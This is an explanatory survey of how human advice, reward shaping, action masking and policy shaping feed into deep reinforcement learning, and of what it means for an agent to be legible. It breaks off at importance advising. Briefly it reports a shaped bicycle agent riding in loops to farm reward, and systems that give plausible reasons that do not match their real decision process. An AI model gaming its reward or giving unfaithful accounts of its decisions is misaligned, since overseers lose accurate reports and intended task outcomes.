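# Human domain knowledge in deep reinforcement learning: teacher advice, action shaping and legibility

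## What does it mean to give a learning agent human knowledge, and to call the agent legible?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it has learned in a neural network with many layers of adjustable numbers.

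Domain knowledge is what people already know about a task before the agent starts to learn it, such as which actions are pointless or dangerous and roughly what a good solution looks like. Researchers have found many ways to pass this knowledge on, mostly to make learning faster or safer. Some also hope that the resulting agent will be easier for people to follow. This is a separate goal, because an agent can learn in a tenth of the time with human help and still be just as opaque.

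### Learning by trial and error

A warehouse robot, for example, moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of nine columns and seven rows. It starts each trial in the middle of the bottom row. The loading bay (goal A) is in the top left corner and the charging dock (goal B) is in the top right. Halfway up, just left of the middle column, is an open stairwell that the robot can fall down. The robot's current goal is the loading bay. Reaching it earns 10, falling earns −10, and either event ends the trial. Every other move earns 0.

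The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the squares the robot can be on), a set of actions (the four moves), a rule for which state follows from each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The action value, or Q-value, of a move is the expected total discounted reward if the agent makes that move now and then follows its policy.

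At the start the robot has no idea of these values and has to estimate them. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the update rule of Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that estimates the action values of the best possible policy:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward, and $s_{t+1}$ the next state. The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the old estimate.

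Suppose the robot is in the top row, two squares short of the loading bay, and its estimate for moving left is 4. It moves left and earns 0. A second move left would enter the bay, and the robot already estimates that move at 10. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate for the first move is 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4) = 6.5. With further visits, the estimate approaches 9, the value of a reward of 10 that comes one step later.

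The robot must also explore, because it can't learn about moves it never tries. In a common method called ε-greedy, the robot takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

Sixty-three squares with four moves each need only 252 estimates, which fit in a table. A robot that steers by camera can't use a table, since it will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table with a Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values and so applies what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Its successor, the Deep Q-Network, learned 49 Atari games with the same architecture and settings, using only the pixels and the score as inputs. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) counts this small need for domain knowledge among the Deep Q-Network's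 main contributions.

### Why people put the knowledge back

Learning from scratch is slow. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a good policy for one video game. Sparse reward causes much of the difficulty. If all the robot's estimates start at zero, the update above changes nothing until the robot first reaches the loading bay or falls down the stairs. After that, the reward's effect on the estimates spreads back roughly one square per visit.

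Reward can be sparse in two ways, though, which *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes. It can be sparse in time, arriving only at the end of a trial, or in what the paper calls space, meaning that few of the available actions lead to high reward. When a task has both, the scarcity of good actions is the main reason learning is slow. If this holds widely, narrowing down the actions should help an agent more than making the reward arrive sooner.

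Exploration can also do damage. A robot that stores its learned values in a table keeps a separate value for each move into the stairwell, so it has to fall in from all four sides before it learns to avoid all four moves. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a warehouse it can destroy up to four robots. A person could have ruled out all four moves with one sentence.

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) would class that sentence as external information. It gives the example of a person who eats some berries, falls ill, and so learns from the environment itself that the berries are poisonous. A friend's warning beforehand would have been external information.

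### Kinds of advice

The literature uses the word "advice" broadly, for constraints, preferences, explanations and even demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani narrow it to teaching signals that a teacher can give without performing the task. Steering the robot to the bay with a joystick is therefore demonstration, not advice. Demonstration requires a teacher who can perform the task, but it remains common. For example, the robot-learning method in *FlashRFCL* (2026), which gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, relies on recorded demonstrations to ease exploration.

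Najar and Chetouani divide advice into general and contextual. General advice can be understood without knowing the agent's current state, so a teacher can write it down before learning starts. Examples are "never enter the stairwell" and "if you are in the top row, go left". Contextual advice makes sense only at the moment it is given. A supervisor who calls out "left!" relies on the robot to connect the word with the square it is on.

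Guidance is contextual advice about what the agent should do next. It may narrow the options to a few actions or name a single action, which is called action advice. Feedback is contextual advice about what the agent has just done. Evaluative feedback grades the action ("good", or −1), while corrective feedback also gives the action the agent should have taken.

A teacher who writes general rules must know the task and the robot's sensors and motors, but needn't be present afterwards. Calling out "left!" takes no such expertise, but the teacher has to be there at the right moment, and the agent has to work out how far the advice extends, for example whether it was about the stairwell or the bay. Grading moves is easier still but less informative, because the agent must keep trying moves until it finds a good one.

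People also don't keep to these categories. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which teachers who could only grade past actions used the grades to hint at future actions. The learning algorithm treated the hints as grades, which made learning worse. Performance improved significantly once the teachers had a second channel for guidance.

Bignold and colleagues sort help by timing instead, into planned assistance, which comes in full at a set time, and interactive assistance, which can come at any time while the agent is running. The two schemes mostly match, but a supervisor who comments on each move in a recording of yesterday's run is giving contextual advice when the agent isn't running.

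Najar and Chetouani identify four points where advice, whatever its form, can enter the learning process, ordered along the path from reward to behaviour.

| Where advice enters | What it changes | When the supervisor says "left!" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent learns from (reward shaping) | Moving left earns a bonus |
| Value | The agent's estimates of action values | The estimate for "left" on this square goes up |
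| Policy | The agent's action probabilities (policy shaping) | "Left" becomes more likely on this square |
| Decision | The one action the agent is about to take | The robot goes left this time |

Unlike the other rows, the last row describes advice that only biases a decision, without changing the agent's stored values or its policy. The agent therefore learns from this advice indirectly, from what happens after it goes left.

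Action shaping means changing which actions the agent can take or tends to take, and it belongs mainly to the bottom two rows. It includes masking (setting the probability of certain actions to zero), biasing the choice of action, and overriding it. In the games literature, *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) uses the narrower term "action space shaping" for redesigning the set of actions before training, by removing buttons, merging several into one, or turning smooth mouse movement into a few fixed steps. This form of action shaping is done once and applies in every state. Entrants in Minecraft competitions, for instance, often remove "sneak" and "backward", because an agent that has both "forward" and "backward" tends to jitter on the spot. Removing actions takes domain knowledge and may remove something the agent would have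 needed. It also doesn't always help. In a simple reach-the-goal game, agents learned more slowly the more buttons they had, but in Atari games removing the unneeded buttons made no clear difference on average.

### From the advice taker to neural networks

People have wanted to instruct machines in words for about as long as artificial intelligence has existed. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that would draw conclusions from sentences people gave it in logical form. The printed version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), describes how some conclusions would be imperative sentences, and the program would carry out the action when it deduced one. The program would act on advice without any trial and error.

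Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues later built what Najar and Chetouani call the first working advice-taking system, a card player whose concepts, rules and heuristics people wrote as expressions in the programming language LISP. Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik then combined advice with reinforcement learning. Their system, RATLE, translated if-then rules and simple loops into part of a neural network that estimated Q-values, and the network kept learning from reward. Advice thus became a starting point that experience could revise. It also became harder to find than a written rule in the card player, because a rule absorbed into a network's weights may or may not still govern what the agent does.

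### Four things "legible" can mean

Legibility, broadly, is how well an observer can work out what the agent is doing and why. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of legibility or its near-synonyms. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that it still had no clear definition for policies. At least four different abilities go by these names, and the warehouse robot can have any one of them without the others.

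Goal legibility means that an observer can infer the robot's goal from its movements. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formalised this sense of legibility for robotics. Suppose the robot begins by moving two squares left along the bottom row. Anyone who knows the two possible destinations will guess that it is heading for the loading bay. But 28 equally short routes to the bay remain, and the observer can't tell whether the next move will be left or up.

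Predictability is how easily an observer can forecast the robot's next move. If the robot drives straight up the middle column on every trip and turns only at the top, a warehouse worker can forecast six moves in a row after a few trips, but can't tell until the turn whether the robot is going to the bay or the dock. Both habits take ten moves to reach the bay, so the more legible one is no slower here. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish legibility from predictability by what the observer is unsure about: legible behaviour narrows down the possible goals, while predictable behaviour narrows down the possible plans for a known goal. They call behaviour explicable if it matches what the observer would have expected.

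People can know what an agent will do next and still not know its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for four different goals, one of which was to lose lives as fast as possible. They asked 100 participants to pick the agent's goal using various explanations. Participants who read a plain description of the agent's next action were right 28.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, accuracy was 53%. Participants were often overconfident, and with the next-action descriptions, their more confident answers were less accurate.

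Simulatability is how easily a person can work through the policy itself by hand and arrive at its output. Lipton asks whether someone could step through every calculation in reasonable time. A printed card with one move for each square passes easily, but a network with a million weights fails, even if it sends the robot along the same route and the worker forecasts that route perfectly from habit. A rule list that takes five minutes to work through at a desk is simulatable but too slow to help somebody standing in the robot's way.

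Kohler and colleagues follow Lipton in splitting simulatability further, into the effort of computing one action and the effort of reading the whole policy. A big decision tree can be easy in the one respect and hopeless in the other, because each decision uses only a single path through it. (Some work on explanations uses the word differently. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) it means how well someone can predict a model's outputs from the explanations that come with it, which is closer to predictability.)

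Finally, the observer may have a true explanation of what produced the action. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility for how convincing people find it, as in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Suppose the robot's screen shows "keeping clear of the stairwell" whenever it swerves, but the network is responding to yellow floor tape around the stairs. The message is plausible but unfaithful, though observers can still use it to predict when the robot will swerve until somebody moves the tape.

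Some systems produce such messages by design. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played the arcade game Frogger. They used the recordings to build a training set for a network that translates a game-playing agent's states and actions into human-sounding reasons. They state that these reasons need not match the agent's real decision process. In their second experiment, people compared agents that played identically but expressed themselves differently, and found the human-sounding reasons more satisfying than the alternatives.

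An explanation can also be accurate but unhelpful. "This action had the highest Q-value" correctly explains why a Q-learning robot turned left, but a worker in the aisle can't tell from it where the robot is going or what it will do next.

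## How can an expert's advice change which actions the agent takes?

Of the four places where advice can enter learning, reward affects the agent's behaviour least directly. When an expert changes the warehouse robot's reward, the robot still has to find out by trial and error which moves now earn reward, and it may find some that the expert didn't have in mind.

### Paying the agent to follow advice

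Suppose an expert adds a bonus of 1 for every move that brings the robot closer to the loading bay. Suppose also that reaching the bay earns 1 instead of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot starts three squares away. If it drives straight to the bay, it collects three bonuses and the bay's reward, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 3.52. If it moves one square closer, backs up, and repeats this forever, it collects a bonus on every other move, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. A robot that learns to maximize this reward therefore never arrives. With the bay's reward at its original 10, a bonus of 1 would do no harm from this square, but a bonus of 4 would again make moving back and forth give the higher total.

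Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, report that when the agent received a seemingly reasonable shaping reward, it rode in a loop and collected the same reward repeatedly.

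The bonus in the robot example pays for progress but charges nothing for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to set the charge. The expert gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

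Over a trip through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the discounted extras add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and latest states' potentials cancel. If the trip goes on forever, discounting shrinks the latest state's term to zero. If it ends, the expert has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's total from a given square therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

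If the robot's potential is minus the number of moves to the bay, a move from three squares away to two now earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the move back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. Circling forever earns a discounted total of 3.00. Driving straight in earns the same 3.00 in extra reward plus 0.81 for the bay itself, so it beats circling by exactly what the bay was worth before the expert's advice.

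Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the expert knows more about the task in question. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.) Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its action values. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the robot better first guesses, which can save a great deal of exploration. But if learning runs to completion, the robot ends up with a policy it could have found alone, so the most shaping can do for an observer is influence which of several equally good routes the robot takes.

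### Advice that isn't a potential

People giving advice such as "go left here" are thinking about actions, and rarely in terms of a potential Φ(s), which rates states. One can define a potential Φ(s,a) for each state-action pair, but the leftover term −Φ(s,a) then depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back whenever it chooses an action.

In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to spare the expert this work. The expert gives bonuses for any actions they choose, and a second learner alongside the agent gradually learns a potential whose extra rewards match those bonuses. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if this potential starts at zero everywhere, the agent has nothing to add back and the best policy does not change.

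Behboudian, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the argument fails. The sum still telescopes when the potential changes over time, but the leftover term is the potential at the current moment, not its value at the start, so starting at zero protects only the first move. They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration.

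Correcting this by adding back the current potential restored the best policy despite the bad advice. But with a good expert on the same grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. In this method, bonuses make the potential of the advised moves more and more negative. The agent therefore adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the moves the expert recommended.

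Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary action values Q from the task and, separately, advice values A from the expert's bonuses. It then picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \xi A(s,a)$$

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches 0. (In the paper, A appears as −Φ.)

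Suppose the robot values turning left at 0.4 and turning right at 0.5, and the expert's advice adds 0.3 to left and nothing to right. With the advice at full weight, the robot turns left, because 0.7 exceeds 0.5. The two actions tie when 0.4 + 0.3ξ = 0.5, where ξ is the advice's weight, so the robot turns right once the weight falls below one third. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 50 episodes, this happens in episode 35. A worker who has watched the robot turn left 34 times then sees it turn right, although neither the expert's opinion nor the robot's estimates have changed.

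Once the weight on the advice reaches zero, PIES is an ordinary learner, so the advice can't spoil the final policy if enough training follows. On the two-by-two grid, it found the shortest route with both experts, and good advice made it slightly faster. Behboudian and colleagues then tested it on two larger tasks. In a 20-by-20 grid, the expert rewarded every move right or down, towards a goal in the bottom right corner. In cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the expert rewarded pushing in the direction of the lean. PIES beat the unadvised learner in both tasks, but they tested only good advice there, so their evidence on bad advice comes only from the two-by-two grid. They also set the decay according to the quality of the advice, 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, but an expert who doesn't know that the advice is bad would have no reason to choose 5.

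### Blocking actions

A mask takes effect before the agent has learned anything. In many deep reinforcement-learning agents, the policy is a network that outputs one score for each action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. Policy-gradient training then adjusts the scores so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

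Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose equal scores give each a probability of 0.25. To block the third action, a mask replaces its score with a large negative number before the softmax, which changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If the agent then takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradients for the four scores are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, compared with 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 without the mask. Because the blocked action's gradient is zero, the update leaves the network's original score for it unchanged.

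They tested masks in a small real-time strategy game whose agent must select the unit it wants to command. Usually only two units are available, so a random choice picks an available one about one time in eight on the smallest map and one time in 300 on the largest. With masks on the choice of unit and target, agents solved the resource-gathering task on all four map sizes. Agents that instead had to learn the same rule from penalties for invalid choices did well only on the smallest map and averaged at most one point out of 40 on the others.

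This kind of mask removes choices that can't work under the rules of the game. An expert can also block moves that are legal but foolish. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) did this for Pommerman, a game in which two teams of two try to blow each other up on an 11-by-11 board. Each agent can move in four directions, stand still or place a bomb, which goes off ten steps later. The game's own reward comes only at the end. Agents have to use bombs to clear their way, and they very often kill themselves while learning.

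Gao and colleagues put a filter between the network and the game. It blocks four kinds of action:

- stepping into a square that will be in flames on the next step
- stepping into a square from which there is no escape before a bomb goes off
- placing a bomb when a teammate is too close
- placing a bomb while standing within range of another one

The team used a filter to rule out certain actions and let the agent discover the rest. They came second among the learning agents in a competition at the NeurIPS 2018 conference. This result doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the team also used shaped rewards and a graded series of opponents, and the paper has no comparison without the filter. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* provides some of the missing evidence by showing that, in the same game, pruning moves that would surely kill the agent significantly improved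 learning.

Gao and colleagues trained against agents that moved at random, placed no bombs, and had the same filter. The trained network's win rate in these games never reached 20%, and nearly all the other games were draws. Evidently the filter's four rules are enough to keep even a randomly moving agent alive most of the time. Someone who watches the trained agent dodge a blast could easily credit the network for a move that was due to the filter. The rules are easy to read, and an observer can learn from them several things that the agent will never do, but not which of the permitted moves it will choose.

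Blocking by rule of thumb can also remove a good move. The Pommerman filter treated moving bombs as if they stood still, for example. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an expert needs to know to avoid this. Suppose the expert can estimate the true value of every move to within some error β. The best move may look worse than it is by β, and a rival may look better by β, so the best move can trail by at most 2β. If the expert blocks only the moves that trail the apparent favourite by more than 2β, the best move always survives. And any move that survives is truly at most 4β worse than the best. With estimates good to within 1 point, the expert blocks whatever trails by more than 2 points and knows that no permitted move costs more than 4. (This holds for each move separately. A robot that makes a slightly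 bad move at every step can lose more than that over a whole trip.)

### Multiplying probabilities

A mask rules actions out, but an expert who only prefers one action can use policy shaping to make it more likely while leaving the others possible. Policy shaping multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the expert's, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For example, if the agent's probabilities for three actions are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the expert's are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.02. Dividing them by their sum, 0.31, gives about (0.16, 0.77, 0.06).

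In terms of odds, if the advisor favours the second action over the first by 8 to 1 and the agent favours the first by 5 to 3, the mixture favours the second by 24 to 5. The agent can learn to overrule this advisor, but only once it favours the first action by more than 8 to 1. Advice that rates all actions equally has no effect. If the advisor gives an action a probability of zero, the action is masked, and the agent can't choose it however much experience it gains.

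Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, built this multiplication into the last step of a policy network. They also showed that the network's update is zero when the advisor puts all its probability on one action, as a safety program might when a robot nears the edge of a table. The mixture then gives that action a probability of 1 whatever the network's scores are. They count this as an advantage, because long stretches under the safety program don't corrupt what the network learns elsewhere. But the network also learns nothing from its own updates in the states where the advisor takes over, so it will always need the advisor there.

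The multiplication goes back to Shane Griffith and colleagues, who proposed it in 2013 for teachers who say only "right" or "wrong" after each action. Their method first has to turn these verdicts into a probability. Let C be the chance that any one verdict is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" verdicts minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is a good one is then

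$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C at 0.8, one net approval gives 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98, while one net disapproval gives 0.20. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the result is 0.5 regardless of the number of verdicts.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the action starts out as likely to be good as bad and the teacher's errors are independent. The second assumption is the weaker one, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that the left aisle is blocked will disapprove of "left" every time, and three repetitions of that single mistake count as near-certainty. Plisnier and colleagues also point out that verdicts arrive after the action, so they can't prevent a bad move the first time. They consult the advisor before each move instead.

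### Which action gets the credit?

Whenever an expert or a safety program overrides the agent, the agent carries out a different action from the one it chose, and the learning rule must specify which of the two to use in the update. Suppose the robot is just to the right of the stairwell and chooses "left". A safety program sends it up instead, and it soon reaches the loading bay. If the update credits "left" with what followed, the robot learns that driving into the stairwell leads to 10 points.

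Crediting "up" avoids this. Q-learning can learn from a move the robot didn't choose, because its update depends only on what followed the move. But the robot's estimate for "left" then doesn't change, so the robot keeps choosing "left" and the safety program has to keep stepping in.

Abel and colleagues use a program that blocks the agent's dangerous actions and penalizes it for choosing them. When the agent tries to enter a pit of lava, the program keeps it where it is and gives it a penalty at least as large as the one for falling in. The agent gets no sign that anyone intervened, so it learns that the move brings a large penalty and leaves it in the same place, and it soon stops trying. They tested this in a simple ball-catching game to which they had added a speed limit that was dangerous to exceed, with a program in the role of the human. By the end of training, the unprotected agent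 had learned to obey the limit and performed nearly as well as the protected one, but its total return over the whole of training was about five times worse.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several of these bookkeeping rules on two benchmarks and found that penalizing the agent's own choice worked best. Crediting the safe action helped when the safety layer shifted the agent's choice to the nearest safe action, but hurt when the layer substituted a different action. One likely reason is that the policy would rarely have chosen the substitute itself.

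This matters most for policy-gradient methods, whose updates depend on how probable the action was under the policy that picked it. If an advisor influenced the choice, the agent's own probabilities are wrong for the update. Plisnier and colleagues therefore use the mixed probabilities that produced the action, and a properly implemented mask does the same.

Huang and Ontañón also deliberately tested an incorrect method, choosing actions with the mask but updating the policy as if there were no mask. The agents still learned, and on the smallest map they did better than the others and travelled across the map to gather extra resources. But the policy changed abruptly from one update to the next, and on the largest map the agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% with the correct update.

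### Taking the mask away

Gao and colleagues suggest removing the Pommerman filter once the agent has acquired some basic skills, to free it from any bias in the rules, but they didn't try it. Removing the filter could cause problems, because an agent that has never been allowed to step into a flame has had no update that discourages it from doing so.

When Huang and Ontañón removed their mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. They considered this a fairly good result because the agents could still do something useful and did far better than most agents trained with penalties.

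In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found a much worse collapse. In Craftax, a survival game where most of the 43 actions are useless at any given moment, their best masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. In a simpler corridor task with closed doors, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.3. One notable difference between the two studies, among many, is that Huang and Ontañón masked only two of the eight parts of each action, and their agents had to learn the rest of the rules themselves.

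To find the cause, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the networks' internal activity in states where an action was possible with the activity in states where it wasn't. In masked agents the two were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.8 or more. Because the mask always ruled out impossible actions, training never required the network to distinguish between these states.

Training without a mask also has a problem, which the same paper explains. Early in a game of Craftax, "descend" is useless because the agent isn't on a staircase, and each useless attempt lowers the action's probability. The network uses the same weights for all states, so the probability also falls for staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. It started at 1 in 43, dropped below 1 in 10,000, and stayed under 1 in 100 for more than 100 million frames. When the agent did reach a staircase, it hardly ever went down.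 The agent eventually recovered and scored 43.9 by the end, not far behind the masked agent, without depending on a mask.

Their remedy is to keep the mask during training and also train the network to predict which actions the mask allows. After training, the network's predictions replace the mask. The Craftax agent then scored 43.2. With the true mask it scored 48.8, which was better than masking alone. An engineer can also check where the predictions disagree with the real rules and correct them, which isn't possible with an agent that has only ever had a mask. The method requires correct labels during training, which the games in the experiments supplied.

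A warehouse robot trained with a mask around the stairwell has never fallen in, so it may not have learned to avoid the stairwell. That may be acceptable if the mask stays in place whenever the robot runs. If the mask exists only in the simulator, the robot could fall down the stairs once it is deployed.

### The same teacher, used in four ways

Studies of advice usually test one method against no advice, which makes the methods hard to compare. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) compares four ways of giving the same teacher's advice to the same kind of agent, which defends a simulated computer network against an intruder. The teacher was another agent, trained for 100 episodes, that was competent but easy to surpass. It recommended an action at every step, which a person could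 hardly do.

| How the agent received the advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| A bonus of 2.5 for the recommended action, or 1 for the right machine | No noticeable gain |
| A mask against everything else, lifted in stages | High reward from the start (about 50), a dip to about 40 as the mask lifted |
| An extra training term that penalises giving the recommended action a low probability | Reached the teacher's level by episode 20, against 110 without advice |
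| The recommendation as an additional input to the network | No noticeable gain |

The agents without advice caught up with the fastest group by about episode 180, so the advice helped agents learn sooner but did not improve their final performance. The mask's high initial reward reflects the teacher's skill, because a mask that permits only the recommended action makes the decision for the agent. The reward fell as the mask lifted and the agent's own ability began to show. The extra training term lets the agent choose its own actions, which it does badly at first, but the term changes the network's own probabilities, so the agent loses less when the advice stops.

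The poor result for bonuses comes from one simple scheme that was not based on a potential, so it is weak evidence about reward shaping in general. For agents that received advice as an input, Tholl and colleagues used LIME, which varies the inputs slightly to estimate how much each one affects the output. They found no sign that the agents had learned to turn the recommendation into the corresponding action. In one version, the recommended action was the agent's top choice at the end of training, even though the recommendation itself made the agent less inclined to choose it. The agent therefore agreed with the teacher for some other reason. This check covered only a single state, but it suggests that counting agreements can mislead about whether an agent follows advice.

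A follow-up, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025), combined the methods. Agents trained with a mask and the extra training term performed well from the start and transitioned smoothly when the guidance ended. Agents given a mask and advice as an input started just as well, but performed worse than the unadvised agents as soon as the guidance ended.

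A language model trained on cybersecurity text then replaced the teacher. After 80 episodes of learning only from its recommendations, the agent gave a single action a probability of 99.96% in the state examined. An agent that had learned by itself for 10,000 episodes gave its most likely action 55%. The guided agent was therefore extremely easy to predict, but only while the guidance lasted. Its later learning was unstable, probably because small changes in the action scores can upset the whole distribution when one action has nearly all the probability. When the teacher spread its recommendation over several actions, the average reward after the guidance ended was about 68 instead of 59.

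### Advice from someone who isn't sure

Experts often have only a hunch, which a single probability expresses poorly. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) gives the example of an advisor who knows nothing about a square and therefore gives it a probability of 0.5. The agent can't distinguish this from an informed judgement that the chances are even. If there are four possible moves, 0.5 is also twice the probability the agent would have assumed by itself.

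The method uses subjective logic, in which an opinion has a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$ that add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate $a$, is the probability assumed without any evidence, here 0.25. The opinion corresponds to the probability $b + au$. If the advisor is completely ignorant, $u = 1$ and this probability is 0.25, so the advice leaves the agent's probability unchanged.

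The advisor rates a square from −2 to +2, and the program converts the rating into belief and disbelief, which add up to 1 together with the uncertainty. For a rating of +2 with uncertainty 0.5, belief is 0.5 and disbelief is 0. The program then merges this opinion with the agent's starting probability for each move that leads to the square. Under the merging rule in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), this rating raises a move from 0.25 to 0.40, or about 0.35 after rescaling with the other three moves. If the advisor were certain, the move would rise to 0.57 after rescaling. A rating of −2 with complete certainty reduces the move's probability to zero, which again masks it. When neither side has any uncertainty, the merging rule reduces to multiplying and rescaling, and merging Δ identical verdicts this way gives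 Griffith's formula.

The 2025 paper tests the method on a frozen lake, a 12-by-12 grid in which a fifth of the squares are holes. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent earns 1 if it reaches the far corner and nothing otherwise. Agents without advice earned an average total of 698. The table gives the averages for agents that received advice once, before training. One set of advice came from a program and the other from a person, and both had access to the whole map.

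| Uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal only | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A person who rated only about 14 of the 144 squares raised the agent's success rate from 7% to 98%. The gains over the unadvised agent were statistically significant at uncertainties up to 0.4 but not at 0.6 or above, even though some of the averages at those higher levels look impressive.

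But the advisor was one of the two authors and could see every hole, and the uncertainty was an experimental setting rather than real doubt. The advice was equally well informed in every row of the table, so telling the agent to trust it less could only do harm, and the results show that it did. People state uncertainty because a hunch is sometimes wrong. Testing whether this helps would require advisors who make mistakes and feel less sure when they do.

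## When should a teacher give advice, and who or what can be the teacher?

The advisor on the frozen lake gave all their advice before the agent took its first step. A supervisor who advises the warehouse robot while it learns has to choose when to speak, because nobody can comment on every move in a training run of hundreds of thousands. In 2013, Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor formalized this problem as the teacher-student framework. A teacher who already knows the task can tell a student which action to take, but only a fixed number of times, called the advice budget. The teacher has to use this budget so that the student learns as quickly as possible.

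### Choosing the moment

Under early advising, the teacher names an action at every step until the budget runs out. With a budget of 20, the teacher would guide the robot through its first two ten-move trips to the loading bay and then stop advising. This helps because the robot reaches the goal on its first trip and can start spreading the value of that reward back to earlier squares.

Importance advising saves the budget for states where the choice of action matters most. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual measure of importance, which is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest action values in a state:

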